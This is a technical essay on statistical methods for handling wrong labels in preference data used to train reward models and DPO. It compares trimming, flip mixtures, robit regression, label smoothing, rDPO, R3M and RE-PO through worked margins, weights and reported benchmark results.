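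Robust mixture discriminant analysis depends on its clusters matching the classes. On a dataset of seven forest types, it was almost unaffected by wrong labels but never exceeded 68% accuracy, while a random forest's accuracy fell from 94% to 79%. Some of the types had no cluster of their own. Preference pairs would probably have a similar problem. Clusters based on the text of a pair are likely to reflect topic or length, and the order of the two responses is arbitrary, so about half of the labels in every cluster would favour the first response, whether or not any were wrong.

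### Trimming implausible points

Cappozzo, Greselin and Murphy (2019), in *A robust approach to model-based classification based on trimming and constraints*, use the labels to fit the model but remove the points that match their labels worst. The user chooses what share to trim. The algorithm estimates each group's centre and spread from a few random points with that label, then computes every point's density under its labelled group. It removes the points with the lowest densities, re-estimates the groups from the rest, and repeats the trimming until it removes the same points twice in a row. It runs from many random starts and keeps the best fit. A second version also uses unlabelled points.

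Trimming gives every point a weight of 0 or 1. In the example above, a modest trimming share would remove the points at −4, 4 and 8 and keep the one at 2.1. To find out why a trimmed point was implausible, Cappozzo and colleagues then assign it to its most probable group and compare that group with its label. This works for the points at −4 and 4, but it would make the outlier at 8 look like a wrong label. The distance check used by Hubert and colleagues is useful for this reason.

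Their main simulation mixed both kinds of contamination. Each dataset had three groups in two dimensions, with 200 labelled and 400 unlabelled points. Half of the contaminated points were members of the third group relabelled as the first, and the other half were randomly labelled points scattered over a large square. Trimming removed 15% of the labelled points and 5% of the unlabelled ones. The table gives the average percentage of unlabelled points each method misclassified over 1,000 datasets, by the share of labelled points that were contaminated.

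| Method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal groups, no protection | 0.9 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| The same, with unlabelled points | 0.8 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 14.2 | 16.6 | 18.6 |
| Robust mixture discriminant analysis | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Robust linear discriminant analysis | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| Trimming | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
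| Trimming, with unlabelled points | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

Trimming removed nearly all of the damage until the contamination exceeded the trimming share. Robust linear discriminant analysis, an older method, was nearly as stable but started from a higher error because it assumes that all groups have the same spread, which was false here. Robust mixture discriminant analysis did worse than expected from its own tests, probably because its clustering step has no protection against outliers. Its error also varied widely between datasets. Unlabelled points made the unprotected method worse because it first learned from the wrong labels and then fitted the unlabelled points to what it had learned.

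The switched labels in this simulation were easy to find because the centres of the first and third groups are about eight of the first group's standard deviations apart. A typical switched point was a more extreme version of the point at 4 in the example. The results therefore give little idea of how trimming would cope with wrong labels near a boundary.

Cappozzo and colleagues tested trimming on real measurements, the infrared spectra of 530 samples of Irish honey, some pure and some diluted with dextrose syrup or beet sucrose. They labelled 10% of the beet sucrose samples in the training set as pure. With half of the data used for training, the version with unlabelled points trimmed every mislabelled sample and then assigned all of them to the right group. With a tenth of the data, it trimmed 73% of them, though each run had only about one mislabelled sample. A support vector machine,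 a standard classifier with no special protection against wrong labels, made slightly fewer errors than trimming with the larger training set (2.5% against 2.9%), but it doesn't produce a list of suspect labels.

Another option is to model the label flips directly. *GMM Discriminant Analysis with Noisy Label for Each Class* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) treats the true class as a hidden variable and uses EM to estimate the probability that each class's labels change into another's. With a 10% flip rate in the example above, the label A has a 0.3% chance of being right at 4, an 86% chance at 2.1 and practically a 100% chance at −4, so an outlier with a plausible label keeps its full weight. This model discounts labels that are probably wrong, whereas the contaminated normal discounts any unusual observation. Neither model discounts the close call much.

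### What makes a preference label wrong

In these examples, each point had a true group, and a label was wrong if it gave a different one. A preference label can be wrong only relative to what the annotator thinks or what the developer wanted to know. Labels can look inconsistent for at least five reasons, only some of which involve a flip.

The simplest error is a slip. The annotator prefers one response but clicks on the other, which flips the label. An annotator who misreads an instruction records what they think but answers the wrong question, perhaps choosing the more polite response when the task was to choose the more accurate one. This also flips the label if the two questions have opposite answers, and the annotator will probably repeat the mistake on similar pairs.

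In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) mention both kinds of error and propose a way to tell them from legitimate variation. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. At least a month later, they reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error if the annotators who chose it rejected every explanation they had given for it. By this standard, about 15% of the distinct labels were errors, but an average of 1.5 acceptable labels per item remained. The items came from a collection chosen for disagreement, so these figures are not typical. Automatic methods that use a classifier's behaviour during training to find wrong labels did much worse than people at separating errors from legitimate variation, and worse than GPT-4.

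People also contradict their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Nobody was better placed to know what these participants wanted, but when their two choices conflicted, it is hard to say which was wrong, and perhaps neither was. Someone who picks a given response with a probability of 0.8 each time will repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), even if no label is flipped.

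A cycle is a set of choices in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No scores can reproduce it, since A's score would have to exceed itself. An annotator might produce a cycle through carelessness or by applying a different criterion to each comparison. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds cycles of the second kind from existing ratings by comparing some responses on honesty and others on helpfulness. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that a group can produce a cycle even if each member is consistent. If three annotators rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. All nine labels are correct, but fitting Bradley–Terry to them gives the three responses the same score, so every margin is zero and no label stands out. Datasets with only two responses per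 prompt cannot reveal cycles.

The remaining case is a minority opinion, where the annotator makes no mistake but most others would choose differently. This seems to be common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual annotations in two datasets. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Strong preferences in both directions were rarer, at 11% and 15% of all pairs. They also read a sample of all the pairs with disagreement to find the reasons, often more than one per pair. Differences in length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, prompts with several possible readings to 20% and 22%, and factual errors or other defects in a response, which one annotator may have missed or minded less, to 14% and 24%.

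A label that reflects a minority opinion is correct if the developer meant to record each annotator's own preference, but it counts as a flip if the developer meant to record the majority's preference, even though the annotator did exactly as asked.

### Correct labels that go the other way

Even when Bradley–Terry scores are exactly right, many labels on close pairs will contradict them. If 60% of careful judges prefer one of two responses, the correct margin between them is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. About 40 of every 100 labels will then favour the other response and so have a negative margin, even though none of them is wrong.

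Even with random flips, most labels that contradict the scores are correct when careful judges split 60 to 40. At a flip rate of 10%, 36 of the 40 minority labels stay as they are, and six of the 60 majority labels are flipped to match them. Of the 42 labels that now contradict the scores, 36 (86%) are correct. The figure was the same for the label at 2.1, where the other group also had a probability of 60%. If 99% of careful judges agreed, about 11 labels in 100 would contradict the scores, and only one of those would be correct.

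For the close pair, removing the suspicious labels would do more harm than leaving them in. With the flipped labels included, the split is 58 to 42, and the fitted margin would be 0.32 instead of 0.41. Deleting all 42 labels with a negative margin would leave 58 that all agree, and the fitted margin would grow without limit.

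## What replaces distance when the observation is a choice between two responses

The weights in contaminated normal and t mixtures depend on how far an observation lies from the centre of its group. A preference label takes only two values, so it has no such distance, and the weighting needs another measure of how badly a label fits. An analyst could instead fit the mixture to the features of the responses, or model the annotator's choice with heavy-tailed errors. The flip mixture, whose hidden groups are flipped and unflipped labels, suits preference data best.

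### Distances between feature vectors

A reward model with a linear final layer turns each response into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and scores the response with a weighted sum of them. Subtracting the rejected response's feature vector from the chosen one's gives a difference vector d, and the same weighted sum applied to d gives the margin between the two scores. Unlike a label, d has a position in feature space, so an analyst can fit a contaminated normal or a t-distribution to the difference vectors in a dataset. A flipped label swaps the chosen and rejected responses, which turns d into −d.

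Suppose there is only one feature and d is normally distributed around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1 when the label is correct. A typical flip then lies at −1.5. A pair at 4.5 almost certainly has a correct label, and the choice was unusually clear. Both lie three standard deviations from the centre, so their squared distance is 9. With the parameters used earlier, the contaminated normal gives each a weight of 0.39, and the t-distribution gives each 0.38. The weights are the same for the flip and the clear choice because squared distance ignores which side of the centre a pair lies on.

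With one feature, this confusion would be rare. Among 1,000 pairs with 100 flips, about 50 flips and one correctly labelled pair would lie at −1.5 or below, and one correctly labelled pair would lie at 4.5 or above, so nearly all the pairs with low weights would be flips. The method fails when there are many features and most are unrelated to which response is better. With 4,096 independent features, only one of which matters, the squared distances of correctly labelled pairs average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. A flip adds 9 on average, which is far too little to notice.

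A better model puts the flips in a group of their own, centred on −1.5, instead of in a wide group centred on 1.5. If the two orders of a pair are equally likely beforehand, the probability that d has the right sign is

φ(d; 1.5, 1) / [φ(d; 1.5, 1) + φ(d; −1.5, 1)] = σ(3d).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a margin of 3d. At a flip rate of 10%, the label at −1.5 now has a 9% chance of being right, and the label at 4.5 is practically certain to be. With more features, the formula becomes σ(2μᵀS⁻¹d), where μ is the centre of the correctly labelled pairs and S is their covariance matrix. Features that don't help distinguish the better response from the worse one drop out. The margin is therefore the natural replacement for squared distance, and it keeps the sign.

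### Heavy-tailed errors behind the choice

The Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent form with a hidden number z, equal to the margin m plus a random error. The annotator makes the recorded choice if z is above zero. Logistic errors give Bradley–Terry, normal errors give probit regression, and t-distributed errors give robit regression, which Chuanhai Liu named in 2004. Under robit regression, the recorded label has probability F_ν(m), where F_ν is the cumulative distribution function of the t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom.

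Lewandowski, Liu and Vander Wiel (2010), in *Parameter Expansion and Efficient Inference*, set out an EM algorithm for it. As in the t mixture, each error is normal with variance 1/τ, where τ is a hidden number that plays the role of u. The difference is that the algorithm observes only which side of zero z lies on, so the E-step has to infer both τ and z. Written for the margin of the recorded label, the expected value of τ is

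weight = F_{ν+2}(m√(1 + 2/ν)) / F_ν(m).

The E-step also fills in an estimate of z, which exceeds the margin by f_ν(m) / F_{ν+2}(m√(1 + 2/ν)), where f_ν is the density that belongs to F_ν. The M-step then fits the margins to these estimates by weighted least squares. A label's pull is the strength with which it pushes its own margin upwards, and here it equals the weight times the gap between the estimate of z and the margin. The numerator of the weight cancels, which leaves

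pull = f_ν(m) / F_ν(m).

The table gives these quantities for ν = 4. Margins are in units of the t-distribution's scale, so they do not correspond exactly to Bradley–Terry margins.

| Margin | Weight | Gap between estimated z and margin | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −1.5 | 0.56 | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| −3 | 0.26 | 3.79 | 0.99 |
| −5 | 0.12 | 6.12 | 0.71 |
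| −10 | 0.03 | 12.06 | 0.39 |

As the margin m becomes more negative, a label's weight falls as 1/m², but its pull, the weight multiplied by the gap between z and m, falls only as 1/|m|. This is because z must have been above zero for the annotator to make the recorded choice, so the gap grows in proportion to |m|. The tail of the t-distribution gives the same result. Far from the centre, the density is proportional to |m|^−(ν+1) and the area beyond m is about |m|/ν times the density, so the pull, which is the density divided by that area, is about ν/|m|. Pull falls at the same rate in the t mixture, where it is about (ν + 1) divided by the distance. Replacing distance with a choice therefore preserves the t mixture's behaviour, but the protection is weak, since a label with a margin of −10 still pulls 19 times as hard as one with a margin of 3.

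*On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation* (Hayashi and Eguchi, 2025) measures sensitivity by the product of the pull and the margin. The product matters because a large difference in features can increase both the margin and the label's effect on the parameters. In probit regression the product grows without limit, and by the paper's general result it does so in logistic regression too. With t-distributed errors and ν = 1, the product stays bounded but does not go to zero, which is consistent with a pull of ν/|m|.

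Another approach changes the loss but keeps the logistic model. One such loss is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The size of its gradient with respect to the margin is proportional to p(1 − p)², where p is the model's probability of the recorded label, so a label's influence shrinks exponentially as its margin becomes more negative. In simulations with 400 observations, some of which had their outcome probabilities reversed, models fitted with such losses classified new data better than those fitted by maximum likelihood, and the stronger versions of these losses did best when there were more errors.

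*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes robit regression as more robust than logistic or probit regression when noise flips the labels. This is true at extreme margins, but the probability of an error under the model still becomes very small on obvious pairs. At a margin of 10 with ν = 4, it is about three in 10,000, whereas an annotator can click the wrong button however obvious the answer is.

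### The flip mixture

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fitted rewards to people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. It assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because the human error rate does not fall to zero as the difference in reward grows. Half of random answers match the judgement the person would have given, so this is the same as a 5% chance that a label is flipped.

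In general, a label can enter the data in two ways. The annotator's judgement agrees with it, with probability p = σ(m), and no flip occurs. Or the judgement goes the other way and a flip, with probability e, reverses it. The total probability of the recorded label is

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p,

and the loss is −log q. Since q can never fall below e, a single label can never cost more than −log e, which is 2.3 at a flip rate of 10%. The Bradley–Terry loss has no such limit.

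The posterior weight is the share of q that comes from unflipped labels:

w = (1 − e)p / [(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)].

This has the same form as v in the contaminated normal, the probability that a point is good. The odds of p are e^m (with e here the base of natural logarithms), so the odds of w are those odds multiplied by (1 − e)/e, with e again the flip rate. Taking logarithms gives

w = σ(m + log((1 − e)/e)).

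The weight is therefore a logistic function of the margin, shifted by a constant. With a flip rate of 10%, the constant is log 9, or about 2.2, so a label is more likely flipped than correct when its margin is below −2.2.

| Margin | Model's probability of the label, p | Posterior weight, w | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
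| −5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Pairs with margins of 3 and −3 get very different weights, whereas a weight based on squared distance from zero would be the same for both. At a margin of zero, the weight is 1 − e, because the model rates both responses as equally likely to be preferred and the general flip rate, e, is the only reason to doubt the label.

The weight depends heavily on the assumed flip rate. A label with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.83 if the flip rate is 1%, 0.31 if it is 10% and 0.17 if it is 20%.

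### Why a suspect label never pushes backwards

The pull is the slope of log q with respect to the margin. The slope of p is p(1 − p), so

pull = (1 − 2e)p(1 − p) / q.

Substituting the definition of w reduces this to

pull = w − p.

The model's probability that the annotator's real judgement favours the recorded response is p before the label is taken into account and w afterwards. The label's pull on the margin equals the change in this probability, w − p.

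If the flip rate is below one half, a label is always some evidence for the response it names, so w is greater than p and the pull is positive. The pull from a suspect label may be close to zero, but it never lowers the margin. Xu and colleagues derive the same pull in another form, with a flip rate that can differ between pairs, and note that the pull is zero at a flip rate of one half and reverses above that.

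The pull is largest midway between the margin where p is one half and the margin where w is one half. For a flip rate of 10%, this midpoint is −1.1, and the pull there is 0.5. The pull falls off symmetrically on either side, so a label at a margin of −5.2 has about the same pull as one at 3. The most influential labels are therefore mildly surprising, and many of them come from close pairs.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, fit the flip mixture by EM, with a separate reliability for each annotator. Their E-step computes w, and their M-step minimises

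−[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)],

while holding w fixed. The second term is needed because a flip is informative. A bad point in a contaminated normal tells little about the centre, but a label known to be a flip would tell exactly as much as a correct one, in the opposite direction.

Cao and colleagues write that when w approaches zero, the second term "flips the optimization direction" towards the true preference. This does not happen at the parameters that produced w, where the slope of their loss also gives a pull of w − p, which is positive as long as the annotator's estimated reliability is above one half. The direction flips only if w is out of date or comes from another model. For example, if a label got a weight of 0.06 when its margin was −5, and training on other pairs then raised p to 0.20, the label will pull its margin down until the weight is recomputed.

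The same loss also shows how much the flip mixture relies on other pairs. With w fixed, the loss is lowest where p equals w. At a flip rate of 10%, this puts the margin 2.2 above its previous value. If the model could set each margin independently, every complete round of EM would raise every margin by 2.2, whether or not the label was right. A flipped pair with a starting margin of −5 would be at −2.8 after one round and 1.6 after three, where its weight would be 0.98. Only the features it shares with correctly labelled pairs can keep its margin from rising this way.

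### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

Most of the early work on noisy preferences used simpler corrections, which also need an assumed flip rate. Label smoothing replaces each label by a mixture of itself, with weight 1 − e, and the opposite label, with weight e:

loss = −(1 − e) log p − e log(1 − p).

In DPO, the smoothed loss is called conservative DPO, or cDPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit the method to Eric Mitchell and derive it from the flip mixture. Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The smoothed loss is therefore never smaller than the flip mixture's loss, −log q, and minimising it minimises an upper bound on that loss. It is also the M-step loss above with every posterior weight fixed at 1 − e, so unlike the flip mixture,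 it does not adjust the weight for individual labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues then propose their own loss, called robust DPO or rDPO. If L(m) is the Bradley–Terry loss, theirs is

loss = [(1 − e)L(m) − eL(−m)] / (1 − 2e).

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss that clean labels would have given. For example, if a pair has a true margin of 3 and one label in ten is flipped, a correct label raises the margin with a gradient of magnitude 0.172, and a flipped label lowers it with a gradient of magnitude 1.078. The average is 0.9 × 0.172 − 0.1 × 1.078 = 0.047, which is the Bradley–Terry gradient for a clean label.

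Each method's pull has the form "weight minus p", which makes the methods easy to compare. The table assumes a flip rate of 10%.

| Method | Weight | Pull at margin 3 | At 0 | At −3 | At −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Label smoothing | 1 − e = 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | (1 − e)/(1 − 2e) = 1.125 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Flip mixture | w, which varies with the margin | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

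Only the flip mixture treats a suspect label differently from any other. Label smoothing subtracts 0.1 from every pull. This barely affects a label with a margin of −3 but reverses the pull of one with a margin of 3, because the smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2 for every pair. The rDPO correction adds 0.125 to every pull. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that it is "more aggressive in the wrong direction" when a label is flipped, and rely on most labels being correct. Since the pull never falls below 0.125, the rDPO loss for a single label has no minimum, and a flexible model could keep lowering it by raising the margin.

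A method's effect on a single label differs from the margin it converges to over many labels. Suppose that 99% of careful judges prefer one response, which corresponds to a margin of 4.6. If 10% of labels are flipped, 89.2% of a large sample will favour that response. Bradley–Terry, which makes no correction, converges to a probability of 0.892 and a margin of 2.1. Label smoothing shrinks the probability again, to 0.81, and its margin of 1.5 is even farther from the true value. Both rDPO and the flip mixture recover 4.6.

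The flip mixture's loss has its minimum in the right place, and the minimum determines the scores, although Chowdhury and colleagues regard the loss as biased because its average differs from the clean loss. With a constant flip rate, unlimited labels and freely adjustable margins, all four methods would rank the two responses in the same order, because flips compress the scores without reversing them. The case for a correction is stronger when data are limited. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as DPO would need with clean data, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

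They tested their method by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and they flipped 40% of the labels at random. The first row of the table shows the average reward, scored by the classifier, after 1,000 steps of training directly on the pairs. The second row shows the result of training a reward model on the pairs and then using reinforcement learning.

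| Training | Clean labels | No correction | Label smoothing | Unbiased correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on the pairs | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Through a reward model | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

On a dialogue task with Llama 2 7B and an assumed flip rate of 10%, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for label smoothing. The film-review experiment matched the correction's assumption exactly, because the flips were random and had one known rate. That experiment did not include the flip mixture.

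An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, describes each correction as an option for which the user supplies a flip probability. The current manual page, *DPO Trainer*, lists rDPO among more than a dozen standard losses but does not list the flip mixture.

### Very surprising labels

Statisticians call a method redescending if an observation's influence returns to zero as the observation becomes more extreme. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, apply the idea to flips by letting the wrongly rejected response become arbitrarily good. They prove that the influence of such a flip stays bounded under DPO, label smoothing and rDPO but does not go to zero. The pulls in the last column of the table of pulls are likewise still 0.90 or more at a margin of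 −10.

They conclude that no existing method for training on preferences has the redescending property, but their comparison leaves out the flip mixture. Its pull at very negative margins is about ((1 − 2e)/e) · p, which falls exponentially as the margin becomes more negative. At a flip rate of 10%, the pull is about 8p, or 0.0004 at a margin of −10. Robit regression also redescends in this sense, though far more slowly.

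Hölder-DPO, the method proposed by Fujisawa and colleagues, multiplies the part of the influence that depends on the flipped pair by p^γ, where p is the model's probability for the recorded label and γ is a positive constant. With γ = 0.5, a DPO pull of 0.95 at a margin of −3 becomes 0.21, close to the flip mixture's 0.26, and training doesn't require an assumed flip rate. But to estimate the share of flips after training, they assume that the average of p^γ over flipped labels is close to zero when the model is right. That is plausible if flips occur only on clear pairs. The assumption fails on pairs that split careful judges 60 to 40, because a flipped label there has a probability of at least 0.4 under a perfect model.

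### A separate shift for every pair

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a different method, R3M, which gives each pair its own shift δ, so that the probability of its label is σ(m + δ). A positive shift raises the probability of a surprising label without changing the scores. A penalty of λ|δ| keeps most shifts at zero, on the assumption that only a few labels are corrupt.

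For one pair, training minimises −log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|. Increasing a positive shift slightly reduces the first term at a rate of 1 − σ(m + δ) and increases the penalty at a rate of λ. The best shift is where the two rates are equal, which gives

m + δ = log(1/λ − 1).

If the margin is already above this threshold, the best shift is zero. The shifted margin therefore never falls below the threshold. Since the label's pull on the scores is 1 − σ(m + δ), it follows that

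pull = min(1 − p, λ).

Bukharin and colleagues' penalty holds a label's pull constant once the margin falls below a threshold. With λ = 0.5, the threshold is zero, and labels at −3 and −10 both pull with a strength of 0.5 because the shift absorbs any further fall in the margin. Huber's loss treats large errors in a regression the same way. Lowering λ to 0.26 would match the flip mixture at −3, but it would also cap the pull of every label with a margin below about 1. The pull of a label on an evenly balanced pair would then fall from 0.50 to 0.26, compared with 0.40 under the flip mixture.

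The theory covers a setting with a finite number of prompts and responses, bounded rewards, and shifts of limited size on s of the n pairs. An adversary may choose which pairs to corrupt, which is a more demanding condition than random flips. The squared error of the estimated rewards is at most a constant times s/n, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. This bound goes to zero if the corrupted share of the data does, but not if 10% of labels are flipped however large the dataset is.

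The theorem also sets the penalty at 1/n in a loss averaged over n pairs, or λ = 1 for each pair. The pull of a label under Bradley–Terry is always below 1, so this penalty makes every estimated shift zero and reduces the method to ordinary training with bounded rewards. The guarantee therefore gives no reason to prefer R3M to ordinary training, and the case for R3M depends on the experiments, which used smaller penalties.

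Bukharin and colleagues first tested R3M on three simulated robots whose true rewards were known. They generated labels with three kinds of error: more random choices between similar clips, too much attention to the end of a clip, and reversals of the clearest comparisons. They trained with ten random seeds and measured performance relative to training on the true reward. R3M beat the ordinary loss in all but one of the 27 combinations of robot, error type and error rate, although the results often overlapped. For one robot, Hopper, it raised performance from 0.41 to 0.65 at the middle level of random choice. When they reversed the labels of the clearest quarter of comparisons, both methods did badly. HalfCheetah, another robot, scored 0.09 with the ordinary loss and 0.21 with R3M.

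They also added the shifts to DPO and trained Llama 2 7B on existing human preferences, without adding any flips. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the results on 800 prompts per task. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training.

| Method | Dialogue | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO after removing pairs with low margins | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R3M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

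The gains over DPO are a little more than four percentage points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points from chance alone. Removing pairs with low margins did slightly better than R3M on summarisation but worse than plain DPO on dialogue, and it required training twice.

R3M gave a positive shift to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summarisation pairs, and Claude 3 agreed with the labels of these pairs less often than with others. Bukharin and colleagues take this as evidence that both datasets contain errors, with more in the summaries. But a pair gets a positive shift whenever its margin is below log(1/λ − 1), so the percentages depend on the penalty and on how many pairs are close, and are not estimates of the flip rate.

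### Where the flip rate comes from

Methods that use a flip rate need a value for it, and a wrong value changes every weight. In the 2017 work on clips, the rate is fixed in advance. Chowdhury and colleagues treat it as known in their theory and suggest choosing it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. EM can estimate the rate in the flip mixture. Cao and colleagues set each annotator's reliability to the average posterior weight of that annotator's labels, so the estimated flip rate is the average of 1 − w.

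The data may provide little information about how often labels are flipped. Suppose that 90 of 100 labels on one pair favour the same response. A preference probability of 0.90 with no flips would explain this, but so would a probability of about 0.94 with 5% flips or a probability of 1 with 10% flips. More labels on the same pair would not distinguish between these explanations.

The flip mixture can separate flipped labels from ordinary disagreement only by comparing pairs. Under Bradley–Terry alone, the share of labels that contradict the scores falls towards zero as the difference in scores grows. With flips, it levels off at the flip rate, e. The estimate of e therefore depends mostly on very clear pairs and on the logistic curve being the right shape. If the model's scores are too far apart, the mixture will count ordinary disagreement as flips. For example, if careful judges split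 60 to 40 on a pair, the margin should be 0.41. At a flip rate of 10%, a model that sets it at 3 would give each of the 40 dissenting labels a weight of 0.31.

Cao and colleagues prove that their updates recover each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences and are not all one half. In practice, the model has to learn those probabilities from the same labels used to estimate reliability.

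## Experiments that weight preference pairs by the probability that the label is right

Two recent methods use posterior weights to train language models. RE-PO fits the flip mixture by EM and gives less weight to labels that are likely to be wrong. PLC-DPO, published in August 2026, also trains on some pairs with their labels flipped. Both teams report gains over DPO, but RE-PO scored slightly below DPO on average in the PLC-DPO experiments.

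### How RE-PO works

*Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and Cao and colleagues renamed it RE-PO for the ICLR 2026 version. Each annotator has a reliability R, equal to one minus their flip rate. Training uses batches of 64 pairs, with three steps per batch.

1. Compute each label's posterior weight from its current margin and its annotator's reliability: w = σ(m + log(R / (1 − R))).
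2. Take one training step on the M-step loss from the previous section, holding w fixed.
3. Move each annotator's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average weight of that annotator's labels in the batch.

Full EM would set R to the average weight over the whole dataset, which takes a lot of compute to recalculate after every training step. RE-PO instead uses the running average in step 3, which takes much less. On average, RE-PO adds about 11% to training time.

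A label's weight can depend heavily on who annotated it. At a margin of −2, a label has a weight of 0.72 if its annotator's reliability is 0.95, but 0.20 if the reliability is 0.65.

The starting reliability also matters because DPO begins with a model identical to its reference, so every margin is zero and every weight equals R. The average weight is then R, so step 3 leaves R unchanged. Until the margins spread out, RE-PO is equivalent to label smoothing at the assumed flip rate.

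### The recovery theorem

Suppose that careful judges would split 90 to 10 on every pair and that an annotator's true reliability is 0.8. About 74% of this annotator's labels will favour the majority's response. If the model's probabilities are exactly right and the reliability estimate R starts at 0.90, labels for the majority's response get a weight of 0.99 and the other labels get 0.50. The average weight, 0.86, becomes the new R. The next two rounds of full EM give 0.83 and 0.82, and R eventually settles at 0.80.

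Cao and colleagues prove that this always happens if the model is calibrated. At the true R, the weights are correct probabilities, so on average they equal the share of unflipped labels and the update does not change R. Unless every preference probability is one half, the log-likelihood is strictly concave in R, so the update has no other fixed point between 0 and 1.

When the model's probabilities are wrong, the reliability estimate is wrong. In the same example, a model that gave the majority's response a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.90 would lead to an estimate of 0.74. One that gave it 0.80 would lead to an estimate of 0.90. An overconfident model therefore makes annotators look less reliable than they are, and an underconfident one makes them look more reliable.

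To check the theorem, Cao and colleagues randomly flipped labels in copies of UltraFeedback and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on them. The estimated reliability closely followed the reliability they measured with GPT-4o's labels, including in a test with two annotators where only one became less reliable. This is good evidence that RE-PO can estimate how common random flips are, which is easier than identifying which labels were flipped.

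### Muted labels are not reversed labels

As the previous section showed, a low weight trains the model against a label only if the weight is out of date. RE-PO computes each weight immediately before the training step that uses it. So as long as an annotator's reliability is above one half, the algorithm reduces the influence of suspect labels and never trains against them.

The two suspect labels that Cao and colleagues print have weights of 0.037 and 0.011. In the first, the prompt asks for only a category number. The chosen response gives the right number and then continues with a long series of invented problems, while the rejected one adds only a short explanation, so the label does look wrong. If the reliability was 0.9, the margins were about −5.5 and −6.7, and the pulls were about 0.03 and 0.01, compared with close to 1 under DPO. Weighting the labels this way has nearly the same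 effect as deleting them.

Both of these chosen responses are also very long. DPO's implicit reward adds up over the words of a response, so long responses can easily get extreme margins. Two selected examples aren't enough to tell whether low weights go mostly to mislabelled pairs or mostly to pairs with long responses.

### Win rates on AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. Cao and colleagues applied RE-PO to DPO and to three related losses, IPO, SimPO and CPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent from the 2025 version.

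| Loss | Mistral 7B, standard | Mistral 7B, RE-PO | Llama 3 8B, standard | Llama 3 8B, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 40.1 |

The largest gain is 7.0 points, for DPO on Mistral, and the other seven average 2.9. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so several of the gains would be weak evidence on their own. But all eight changes are positive, as are those on Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, where they range from 0.5 to 5.4 points. The revised version also compares RE-PO with label smoothing, a much simpler method that sometimes did better.

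The 7.0 looks fragile because it comes from one of eight settings that Cao and colleagues tried on the same model and benchmark. That setting used a starting reliability of 0.9 and a running-average step of 0.1.

| Changed setting | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Starting reliability 0.99 | 30.9 |
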